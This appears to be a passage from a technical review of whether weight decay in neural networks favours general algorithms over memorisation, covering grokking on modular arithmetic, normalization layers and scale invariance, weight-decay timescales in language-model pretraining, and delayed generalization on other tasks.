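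A simple function also need not come from a simple mechanism. P(f) includes every weight setting that produces f, whatever mechanism the network uses. A network that stores all 12,769 sums modulo 113 as separate entries computes the same function on those inputs as one that uses the rotation algorithm, so both contribute to the same P(f). A high P(f) therefore doesn't show which mechanism is more common among the networks that compute f. The safety argument concerns mechanisms, specifically whether a network contains a compact procedure such as search.

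Carlsmith writes that if these results are accurate, simplicity would also matter as an extra criterion. He still finds the argument from saved parameters the most compelling.

### A rival to weight decay

The prior does not depend on the network having few parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can represent all the relevant functions, adding parameters should not change P(f) much. The Gaussian process calculations, which assume infinite width, also gave results close to those of small trained networks.

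In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight changes no predicted class, so the prior P(f) is exactly the same at any weight scale and can't simply be a preference for small weights. In tanh networks, the effects of the prior and the weight norm are harder to separate, because the networks with the weaker prior also started with a larger norm. Either difference could explain their poor generalization.

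The prior can also produce a critical dataset size, which is one of the main predictions of the circuit-efficiency theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks that compute the correct rule for addition modulo 113 fill 2^(−1000) of weight space and that all other networks guess at random. A guess is right with probability 1/113, or about 2^(−6.8). With 100 examples, guessing networks that fit them all fill about 2^(−682) of weight space, far more than the networks that compute the rule. With 200 examples, the guessing networks' share falls to about 2^(−1364), and nearly every network that fits the data computes the rule. The two shares are equal at about 147 examples.

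This calculation doesn't involve weight decay, so it also predicts a critical size that doesn't depend on the decay strength. Varma and colleagues' finding that ungrokking happens at nearly the same dataset size for different decay strengths therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect of removing weight decay is better evidence. Nanda and colleagues' networks had the same architecture and training data with and without it, and therefore the same prior, but they did not grok without weight decay or dropout. A prior describes how weight space divides among functions, so it can't by itself change the weights of a network that has already memorized its data. In those experiments, weight decay changed them. In networks that generalize as soon as they fit their data, the prior may be enough, and the same bias toward simple functions could remain without weight decay.

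## Does weight decay limit capacity in networks with normalization layers?

For many of the weights in networks with normalization layers, weight decay does not limit capacity. A normalization layer rescales the numbers that pass through it to a standard size, which cancels any change in the size of the weights just before it. Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights without changing the network's output, and it mainly makes them change direction faster during training. But some weights in a transformer still control the size of its outputs, and decay can act on those more directly.

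### How normalization cancels the size of the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, giving z = Wx. Batch normalization takes each unit's value, subtracts the unit's mean over the training batch and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. Layer normalization does the same for one example at a time, using the mean and standard deviation over all the units in the layer. Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm), common in current language models, skips the subtraction:

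RMSNorm(z)_i = γ_i·z_i / √((z_1² + … + z_d²)/d)

Here d is the number of units and γ_i is a learned gain. If a layer's two units output 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, and the normalized values before the gains are 0.85 and 1.13. Halving W changes the outputs to 1.5 and 2 and halves the root mean square, so the normalized values stay the same.

A layer followed by normalization is scale invariant, meaning that multiplying its weight matrix W by a positive constant leaves the normalized output unchanged. With batch normalization, this holds for each unit's weights separately, but with layer normalization it holds only if the whole matrix scales by the same factor, as van Laarhoven (2017) notes in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. In practice, a tiny constant in the divisor breaks the invariance once the weights become extremely small.

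When normalization follows a layer, shrinking the layer's weights lowers their L2 penalty without changing the rest of the loss. The layer can compute the same functions with a weight norm of 0.001 as with a norm of 10. Van Laarhoven concludes that the penalty shrinks the weights without simplifying the function. A matrix that stores a table and a matrix that implements a rule can both shrink almost to zero without affecting the network's output, so neither is more efficient in the sense of the circuit-efficiency theory.

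### Equilibrium norm and rotation

Because the loss doesn't change when W is rescaled, its gradient is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step always makes the weights longer. With learning rate η and weight decay λ as in AdamW, and u for the update before multiplication by η, one step gives

‖W_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²‖u‖²

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖² from the squared norm, and the update adds η²‖u‖². The two balance when

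‖W‖² = η‖u‖²/(2λ)

Each update turns the weights by about η‖u‖/‖W‖ radians, which equals √(2ηλ) at this norm. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is about 0.008 radians, or slightly less than half a degree, per step. The update size cancels out, so layers with large and small updates turn at the same rate. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula.

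Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extend the calculation to AdamW, assuming that gradient noise dominates the updates. AdamW's updates are then perpendicular to the weights on average. Its running average of gradients multiplies the angle per step by √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where β₁ controls the length of the average. At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the angle falls to about 0.0018 radians, but successive steps add up because they point in similar directions.

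The same calculation gives a typical weight size of √(η/(2λ)), or about 0.04 with these settings, far below the limit of 10 that Xie and Li derived for AdamW. This size does not depend on what the layer has learned, so a small norm in a scale-invariant layer is not evidence of a simple function.

Without weight decay, the weight norm keeps growing, so each step changes the direction of the weights less. Researchers describe this with an effective learning rate, which is η/‖W‖ for Adam. For SGD it is η/‖W‖², because the gradient of a scale-invariant layer also shrinks as its weights grow. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate from falling toward zero, so it can still affect which solution training finds.

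### Evidence from trained networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that weight decay helps even where it cannot restrict the function a network can compute. When they trained ResNet32, an image classifier, with SGD on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, weight decay raised test accuracy by 1.2 percentage points without batch normalization and by 4.5 points with it.

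They then used CIFAR-100 to find out which layers were responsible. Every layer except the last had batch normalization. Decay on the last layer made little difference, while decay on the normalized layers produced most of the improvement. In another run without decay, they rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had at the same epoch of a run with decay. This rescaling changes no predictions, but it changes how far later updates turn the weights. The rescaled run closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay.

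Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of weight decay to gradient noise, which has a larger effect when the effective learning rate is higher. If they are right, weight decay in these layers favors reusable algorithms only to the extent that gradient noise does, and there is little evidence that gradient noise favors them.

Kosson and colleagues replaced weight decay with an optimizer that keeps the norm of each neuron's weights fixed and rotates them by the equilibrium angle on average. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.18 with ordinary weight decay, 3.21 without it and 3.18 with the new optimizer. On a translation task, the new optimizer did much worse than ordinary training before tuning, because the original decay had been too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium. After some tuning, it matched ordinary training.

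Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama models with 124 million parameters, one with a weight decay of 0.1 and one without weight decay. With the same learning rate, their losses differed substantially. They then adjusted the second model's learning rate at each step so that its ratio to the weight norm matched the first model's. The average difference in loss fell to 0.005, although the second model's norm grew faster. This was smaller than the difference of 0.011 to 0.016 from changing only the random seed in a similar setup.

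In another run, Liu and colleagues made the norm grow faster late in training than it did under weight decay, and the final loss was lower. This is hard to explain if small weights are beneficial in themselves. But they limit their claim to the loss. Weight decay could still have changed how the model computes its predictions, since two models with equal losses don't necessarily use the same mechanisms.

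### A transformer, part by part

Transformers are not scale invariant as a whole. Each attention or MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" design, a normalization layer rescales a copy of this total before each block uses it, and another does so before the output matrix. Because the normalization comes before the block's matrices, halving one of those matrices usually changes the output. The table shows the effect of halving one item at a time in a pre-norm model.

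| Weights | Effect of halving them alone |
|---|---|
| Query or key matrix, with query-key normalization | None |
| Query or key matrix, without query-key normalization | Attention scores halve, so attention spreads more evenly |
| Value matrix or attention output matrix | The attention block adds half as much to the residual stream |
| MLP matrices | The MLP block's contribution changes |
| Token embeddings | The tokens count for less relative to what the blocks add |
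| Gains before a block | The block receives half the input |
| Output matrix | Every logit halves, so predictions become less confident |

Query-key normalization rescales the queries and keys after their matrices produce them, so both matrices are scale invariant. Qwen3 uses it, and *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 does too, while Llama has only the pre-norm layers. Gemma 3 also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes the value matrix, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix scale invariant too.

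*When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) treats the query, key, value and output projections of GPT-2-style models as almost scale invariant because they come after a layer normalization. But layer normalization cancels only the size of the weights before it, so the size of these projections still matters unless another normalization follows them.

A penalty on one matrix can therefore change the function. The whole network can still avoid the penalty if weight decay does not apply to the gains:

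1. Halve the token embeddings and the last matrix of every block. The residual stream is then half as large everywhere, and the normalization layers cancel the change.
2. Halve every matrix that reads from a normalization layer, including the output matrix, and double that layer's gains. Each matrix is half as large but receives twice the input, so its results are the same.

In a pre-norm model without bias terms, these two steps halve every weight matrix without changing any output. Repeating them can keep shrinking the matrices until the tiny constants in the normalization layers start to affect the outputs. Weight decay on the matrices alone therefore doesn't rule out any function the model can express. If the gains decay too, weight decay again effectively penalizes the matrices that read from them, because a smaller matrix needs a larger gain.

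When Liu and colleagues removed query-key normalization, the average difference in loss between runs with the same effective learning rate was 0.005. The difference rose to 0.018 when they also held the gains constant, even though this brought the model closer to scale invariance. Adjustable gains may let a network compensate for changes in its matrix norms, which could explain the increase, but Liu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

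Whether to apply weight decay to normalization gains is unsettled. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, describe weight decay on the matrices as standard in language-model pretraining. Kosson and colleagues say it is common and good practice to exclude biases and other parameters that are not weight vectors from weight decay. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* treats the choice for gains as unresolved. It recommends no decay for gains that are not directly followed by a matrix, and argues that decay can help for those that are.

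Even if weight decay leaves a network able to represent the same functions, it can affect which one training finds. It shrinks the matrices at every step, and the gains take time to grow in response. Velikanov and colleagues found that giving each matrix its own learned multiplier improved performance, so weight decay and gradient noise had apparently produced a suboptimal norm. Weight decay therefore constrains real models, but where gradient noise sets the norm, the constraint depends little on whether a matrix stores a table or a rule.

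Unlike shrinking a scale-invariant layer, shrinking the output matrix lowers the logits, and the loss gradient then opposes further decay. In an experiment in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer. The efficiency argument is most likely to apply to weights like the output matrix, where the loss gradient counteracts weight decay.

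### Grokking with normalized or fixed-norm weights

The best evidence that weight decay selects a general algorithm comes from a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained without layer normalization. The size of its weights therefore directly affected its logits. Varma and colleagues' simple model relies on the same link.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested what happens when the weight norm can't fall. They trained two small networks without normalization on modular addition. After the networks memorized their training data, the researchers rescaled the weights at every step to hold the total norm at a chosen level. The table gives this level relative to the norm at which unmodified networks generalized.

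| Fixed norm | Median steps, two-layer network | Median steps, attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

At 1.30 times the usual norm, no two-layer network generalized within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. An experiment that stopped at 20,000 steps would have wrongly suggested that a high norm prevents grokking rather than delaying it.

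This is further evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, even in networks where the norm strongly affects its timing. The rescaling also cancels weight decay almost exactly, since decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor. With the total norm fixed, only a more efficient circuit can produce larger logits, so minimizing the loss is enough to favor it. This supports the efficiency theory, but also suggests that a limit on the norm can replace weight decay.

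The norm did not act mainly through the effective learning rate here. In the two-layer network, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value lowered η/‖W‖ by about a third but made generalization take 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold made generalization only 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the effective learning rate, partly because the learning rate had a stronger effect than the strength of weight decay. Decay strength changes the norm only indirectly, so the fixed-norm experiment is a better test of the norm's effect.

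Layer normalization greatly weakened the effect of weight norm on the time to generalize. In an attention network with layer normalization, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed that time by at most a factor of about two. The comparison is not exact, because Truong and colleagues fixed the norms of separate groups in this network but the total norm in the one without normalization. The norm of the output matrix was nearly the same whenever normalized networks generalized, while the total norm varied. This fits the part-by-part analysis, in which the output matrix sets the size of the logits.

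In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, adding layer normalization also stopped networks with a fixed weight norm from generalizing, even at a high effective learning rate. The paper attributes this to normalization making the inputs to attention much larger, which concentrated attention on a few positions and made it hard to train. The failure may therefore have had little to do with the loss of a norm penalty.

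Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, compares ordinary weight decay with a penalty that shrinks small singular values to zero. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so it changes the size of a scale-invariant matrix but not its direction or rank. The low-rank penalty can change its direction and rank. In a two-layer transformer with RMSNorm and query-key normalization, trained on 40 percent of the table for addition modulo 97, test accuracy rose above 95 percent within 3,000 steps with the low-rank penalty but stayed below 50 percent with ordinary decay.

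The result is preliminary because Li did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The strongest decay Li tried was 0.05, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 1. The low-rank penalty also acted on MLP matrices that are not scale invariant. Ordinary decay did produce generalization when the training set was large and the decay was strong. It may have done so by shrinking the weights that still affect the size of the outputs, or by changing the effective learning rate.

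Networks can also generalize with fixed geometry and no weight decay, but only in some settings. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) started networks with embeddings built from waves like those in the rotation algorithm. With projection onto a sphere, all ten networks generalized, after about 720 epochs on average. None did with layer normalization, RMSNorm or no normalization. The variants also differed in the size of the values that reached the output weights, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of normalization. A similar sphere-based setup succeeded in all ten runs of addition modulo 97 but in none modulo 59.

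Applying weight decay to different layers separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help settle the question for transformers. If decay on the scale-invariant weights alone produced grokking, its effect on the learning rate would be enough to explain it. If only decay on the output matrix and the gains produced grokking, the efficiency explanation would be more plausible.

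## Does weight decay have the time and force to act in language-model pretraining?

At the usual setting of 0.1, weight decay has little time to act in a short pretraining run. In a long run it can erase most of the early updates, but the loss never reaches zero, so its gradient still opposes the decay. Most of weight decay's measured effect on the loss seems to come from better optimization rather than from a bias toward small weights.

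### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, show that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of its past updates. Write u_t for the normalized gradient m̂/(√v̂ + ε) at step t. An AdamW step is then

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)θ_(t−1) − ηu_t

With q_t = −u_t/λ, the same step becomes

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)θ_(t−1) + ηλ·q_t

This is the standard formula for an exponential moving average, which mixes a small share of each new value into the old average. After k further steps, an update keeps a share (1 − ηλ)^k of its original size, or about e^(−kηλ). The weight-decay timescale is therefore

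τ = 1/(ηλ)

After one timescale, 37 percent of an update remains, and after three, 5 percent remains. The random initial weights fade at the same rate.

This view treats the updates as given, but each update depends on the weights at that point in training. If decay shrinks something that still lowers the loss, the gradient will restore it. The timescale therefore measures how quickly decay removes what no longer lowers the loss.

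A weight decay of 0.1 can be strong or weak, depending on the learning rate and the length of the run. Wang and Aitchison prove that in fully scale-invariant networks, the weight decay λ matters only through its product with the learning rate η, if the first steps are equally large relative to the initial weights and ε is scaled to match.

### Counting timescales

Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which gives a timescale of 1,000 steps. Their modular-addition network generalized after about 10 timescales. By then, decay alone would have shrunk an early update to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size.

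*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports similar numbers for networks that learned addition and multiplication together, also at a learning rate of 0.001. Lowering the weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the average time to generalize on addition from 13,333 to 97,967 steps, but the average stayed between about 8 and 13 weight-decay timescales at all five nonzero strengths. Networks without weight decay never generalized.

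The proportionality does not hold at the extremes. *Omnigrok* (2022) finds that very strong decay interferes with optimization, while networks with very weak decay generalize sooner than a 1/λ rule predicts, perhaps because of implicit regularization.

Language models train with much lower values of ηλ. Han and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that reaches a given loss with the least computation. Each batch had 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the run took about 14,300 steps. With a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is 25,000 steps. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, the run would have lasted only 0.57 timescales.

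The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell to a tenth of its peak, so its average was about 55 percent of the peak. Total decay was therefore 0.31 timescales. This leaves about 73 percent of the initial weights in the final average, so weight decay can't have erased much in this run.

Han and colleagues also used a version of the model trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 tokens per parameter. At the same batch size, this takes about 100,000 steps, or 4 timescales at the peak learning rate. With a rise in the learning rate at the start and a decay to zero at the end, the total is probably between 3 and 3.8 timescales, which would leave 2 to 5 percent of the initial weights.

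That is still less than half of what the small arithmetic networks typically needed. Ten timescales would take about 350 tokens per parameter at these settings, and a different number at other learning rates and batch sizes. Some models are trained for nearly that long (the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 286 tokens per parameter). The number of timescales needed for grokking also depends on the task and the size of the training set, so ten is only a rough guide for language models.

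### When the learning rate falls

Because τ depends on the learning rate, it lengthens as training proceeds. In the 30-billion-token run, it grew from 25,000 steps at the peak to 250,000 at the end. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, point out that the timescale at any one moment can't determine how much an update contributes to the final weights. That depends on the learning rate at the time of the update and at every later step:

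c_i = η_iλ·(1 − η_(i+1)λ)·…·(1 − η_Tλ)

Here c_i is the coefficient of update i in the final average, and T is the last step.

Suppose a run lasts 4 timescales at its peak learning rate, ignoring warmup. With a constant learning rate, an update made halfway through keeps 14 percent of its size by the end. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the same update keeps 61 percent. Updates from the last tenth of the run lose at most 2 percent, although they are also smaller because the learning rate is low.

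This flatter average lowers the loss. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate decaying linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the learning rate decaying to a tenth of its peak. They attribute the improvement to averaging over more updates, which cancels out more gradient noise.

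It also means that weight decay is weakest at the end of training. In grokking, decay finishes removing the memorized table after the general algorithm has formed. If a general mechanism forms late in a pretraining run, decay may have almost no time left to remove the mechanism that the general one could replace.

### The best weight decay for pretraining

In tests on image classifiers and on small language models that saw their text about four times, Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant as the model or dataset grew. The best λ therefore fell as the dataset grew, and it rose with network width because wider networks used lower learning rates. Keeping λ at 0.1 while lowering the learning rate makes the timescale longer, so larger models may get less decay per step than smaller ones.

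Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, studied training with a single pass through the data. They trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and measured the timescale as a fraction of the run, B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size and D the dataset size, both in tokens. With N parameters, the best fraction is approximately

1.08·(D/N)^(−0.527)

This gives 0.22 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.08 at 140. A well-tuned run should therefore last about 4.5 timescales at the shorter length and 12.5 at the longer, counted at the peak learning rate. Their learning rate averaged half its peak, so the total decay was about half what these counts imply.

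The best λ still falls as training gets longer. Training the same model on seven times as much data takes seven times as many steps, but the best number of timescales rises only by a factor of 2.8, so the best λ falls to about 40 percent of its earlier value. For the OLMo-2 runs, the formula gives a best λ of 0.78 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.31 at 140.

Han and colleagues found somewhat lower values. The table shows the weight decay that produced the lowest validation loss among those they tried. It also shows the length of each run in timescales, calculated at the peak learning rate.

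| Model | Tokens per parameter | Timescales at λ = 0.1 | Best λ tested | Timescales at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best values of λ range from 0.5 to 1.0, well above the default of 0.1. These estimates are coarse because Han and colleagues tried only three values for the largest Llama-2 model and four for the longer OLMo-2 run. The OLMo-2 run also kept its learning rate near the peak for most of training, so the same λ produced more decay than in the runs that the *Power Lines* formula is based on.

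Weight decay values below 0.1 act slowly, which helps explain why they had little effect on the loss. In the smallest model, a value of 0.01 would shrink an early update by only about 1 percent over the whole run.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, saw a similar change with training length. In a 124-million-parameter model, AdamW did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than with 0.1 at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens, or about 135 per parameter. Training without weight decay was clearly worse than using 0.1, and for most optimizers the gap grew with run length. The growing gap fits the finding that small values hardly matter in short runs, because even weak decay accumulates over enough steps.

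They also compared two versions of Muon, one with weight decay on all parameters and one with decay only on the embeddings, the final layer and the scalar parameters. The version with decay on all parameters did much better at three model sizes. Decay on the internal matrices therefore improves the loss, but the comparison doesn't show whether decay changes the mechanisms those matrices implement.

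The loss depends only weakly on the value of λ. For a 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues compared a tuned λ with the default at eight batch sizes. Tuning improved the loss by at most 0.016 at the five smallest batch sizes and by 0.032 at the largest. Two developers could therefore use quite different amounts of weight decay and get almost the same loss. If weight decay does select between mechanisms, it would be hard to tell from the pretraining loss how strong that selection was.

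### Equal fits and competing gradients

In grokking, replacing the memorized table with the general algorithm barely raises the training loss, so even weak weight decay can determine which one the network ends up using if it has enough time.

In single-pass pretraining, the model always has some loss left to reduce, so a smaller norm may reduce accuracy. With an L2 penalty of (λ′/2)‖θ‖², cutting the squared norm by one unit lowers the total objective as long as the loss rises by less than λ′/2.

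AdamW has no such fixed exchange rate, but we can estimate the force on a typical weight. Decay removes ηλθ per step, which is 0.002η for a weight of 0.02 at λ = 0.1. Adam's normalized steps are typically closer in size to η itself. An average gradient only about 0.2 percent of the gradient's typical size is therefore enough to hold the weight in place, or 2 percent at λ = 1. At the default λ = 0.1, weight decay can determine which mechanism the model uses only where the choice barely affects the loss.

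Even a rare pattern can provide enough gradient to offset decay. Suppose a weight gets gradient from only one pattern. With the averaging settings Han and colleagues used, an isolated gradient moves the weight by about 6η in total. Decay takes about 3,000 steps to undo this, so the pattern would have to recur only about once every 6 billion tokens. Real weights resist decay less than this because they serve many patterns at once, and noise from the other patterns makes Adam divide each useful gradient by a larger number.

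If a detail never recurs and helps with nothing else, no gradient stops weight decay from removing it. As in grokking, removing it does not raise the loss on the remaining data. But such forgetting also happens when the network has no general rule to replace the detail, so it is not evidence that weight decay selects algorithms.

The long OLMo-2 run gives a rough measure of how much stronger weight decay worsens validation loss. The loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. Tripling the decay raised perplexity by about 1.2 percent, and increasing it tenfold raised perplexity by about 10 percent.

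Han and colleagues don't report the corresponding weight norms, so these figures don't give a loss per unit of norm. For matrices at the equilibrium norm, a tenfold increase in decay would shrink the weights by a factor of about 3. It would also make their directions change faster, which could explain part of the rise in loss. In the shorter runs, stronger decay lowered the loss until λ passed its best value, so there was no trade-off to measure before that point.

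### Better optimization instead of limited capacity

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) argues that weight decay helps language models by improving optimization and numerical stability. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps. At λ = 0.1 and the peak learning rate, weight decay's timescale was about 16,700 steps, so the run lasted about 3 timescales.

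Models with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the model without decay. This suggests that decay did not act mainly by limiting capacity, which should have made the training data harder to fit. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero without weight decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent.

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the higher effective learning rate that weight decay maintains. Early in training, steps that are larger relative to the weights move the model away from its random initialization faster, but they also add noise that temporarily raises the loss. When the learning rate falls, the noise shrinks and the faster progress remains.

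To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a model with decay. In 32-bit precision, the two loss curves matched throughout training. With bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the models without decay diverged partway through.

Another experiment used longer text sequences and a learning rate of 0.001. Without weight decay, all three bfloat16 runs diverged late in training and never recovered, while runs with decay stayed stable. Runs in 32-bit precision were stable even without decay. Bfloat16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. If the weights themselves are in bfloat16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, because the next number the format can represent above 1 is about 1.008. Near 0.02, the spacing is about 0.0001, so the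 same update changes the weight. Keeping weights small could therefore help training in low precision, regardless of what the weights compute.

D'Angelo and colleagues also question the role of the weight norm when networks train on the same data many times. They trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same value. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but their test errors differed. Minimizing the loss plus a norm penalty therefore doesn't fully determine how well a network generalizes.

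One conjecture is that, in networks whose training loss would otherwise fall to zero, weight decay keeps the loss above zero and so preserves gradient noise, which favors solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Weight decay would then push these networks toward flat solutions. The conjecture is compatible with the circuit-efficiency theory, which concerns two mechanisms with very different norms, but it implies that solutions with equal norms can still differ in important ways.

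Later work mostly supports the optimization account of the loss. In 2026, Liu and colleagues got nearly the same result in matched Llama runs. Wang and Aitchison consider their own view similar, because a longer timescale averages over more data and so reduces noise. For a fixed amount of data, Bergsma and colleagues also treat the timescale and an effective learning rate of ηλ/B as two descriptions of the same process.

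Evidence also suggests that weight decay affects what a model learns in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In the OLMo-2 runs at 20 tokens per parameter, Han and colleagues found that the gap between validation and training loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. Models with stronger decay also learned more from fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. In the long training run, the model with a decay of 0.3 had a slightly higher pretraining loss than the model with 0.1 but did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. At 20 tokens per parameter, a decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning for all four models.

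The effective learning rate could still explain these benefits. This is less likely because Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate along with the weight decay, and stronger decay kept its advantage. But unlike D'Angelo and colleagues, they did not match the effective learning rate at each step. They also describe their evidence on mechanisms as correlational, including the smaller loss gap and the lower rank of the attention matrices. A better test of this explanation would be to train a model without decay on a schedule that matches the effective learning rate, then fine-tune it.

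Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that larger weight decay also improves pretraining loss when a model sees its data several times. This setting is closer to grokking because the model has a chance to fit individual passages.

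## Does delayed generalization occur beyond modular arithmetic and in large-scale pretraining?

Delayed generalization also occurs beyond modular arithmetic, in small networks that classify images, predict properties of molecules or chain facts. It usually requires special conditions, such as oversized initial weights or more than a thousand passes through the data. In language-model pretraining, researchers have found shorter delays that resemble grokking, but they disagree about how to define grokking there, and almost no evidence connects these delays to the weight norm.

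### Oversized initial weights

*Omnigrok* reports grokking on three ordinary tasks, but only when the training set was smaller than usual and the initial weights were several times larger.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Scale of initial weights | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Three-layer ReLU network | 1,000 | 9 | About 0.1 to 1 | Test accuracy rises late, after a time inversely proportional to the decay |
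| Judging film reviews | Recurrent network | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fits the reviews within 100 steps, starts to generalize at about 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules | Graph network | 200 | 3 | 0 | Test loss drops sharply at about 10,000 steps |

To explain this, the researchers trained networks with the weight norm fixed at various levels. Training loss was high below a certain norm and close to zero above it. Test loss was lowest in a middle range of norms and rose on both sides. A network that starts above this range can fit its training data while its norm is still too high to generalize well. Its test accuracy then improves only as weight decay, or some implicit bias, slowly lowers the norm.

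Standard initial weights usually have a norm within or below the good range, so training and test performance improve together. On the film reviews, a network with standard weights and no weight decay generalized early. In a simpler test, small networks learned to imitate another network of the same design, and those with initial weights half the standard size generalized quickly at every strength of decay, including zero. Ordinary training on tasks like these therefore doesn't need weight decay to avoid getting stuck at memorization. The absence of a delay isn't evidence against a preference for general solutions, because such a preference could act from the first training step.

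Modular addition differs in that it groks even from standard initial weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the embeddings. Fitting the sums with random embeddings takes a larger weight norm than fitting them with good ones, so the norm rises during memorization and has to fall again later. With the norm held at 0.8 times its initial value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For handwritten digits, the raw pixels are already a good representation, so improving it raises test accuracy only from about 95 to 100 percent, rather than from chance to 100 percent as in modular addition.

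The molecule network grokked without weight decay, which *Omnigrok* interprets as a sign of implicit regularization. Slow feature learning could also explain it, since large initial weights tend to keep a network in the lazy regime. The effect also depended on scarce data. With large training sets, training and test loss on the reviews and molecules followed similar curves as the weight norm changed, so this kind of grokking could not occur. Language models train on far more data, and *Omnigrok* reports no clear signs of grokking in them.

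### Two-step reasoning over stored facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to what language models have to learn. A model should work out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", without writing out the intermediate step. The training set contained 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, 20 for each, and some of the two-step conclusions that follow from them. The model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.1.

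When the training set had 7.2 inferred facts for each stated fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on unseen conclusions had not exceeded 9.2 percent. It became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the data. If the learning rate stayed at 0.0001, the weight-decay timescale was 100,000 steps, so the model memorized within 0.14 timescales and generalized after about 7, close to the 8 to 13 that small arithmetic networks needed. Stronger weight decay made it generalize sooner, and weaker decay later.

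The ratio of inferred to stated facts had a large effect. At a ratio of 18, the model got 96.7 percent of unseen conclusions right before it had finished fitting the training set. Each stated fact leads to only about 19 conclusions in this world, so at that ratio the model trained on nearly all of them. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio fixed and added entities, the delay, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the amount, determines whether a model groks.

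This finding seems compatible with a critical dataset size. The rotation algorithm for modular addition needs the same weight norm however many sums the training set contains. A model of this invented world has to store the stated facts even if it reasons perfectly, so its general solution needs a larger weight norm as the world grows. The critical number of inferred facts, above which memorizing them needs a larger norm than the general solution, should then grow in proportion.

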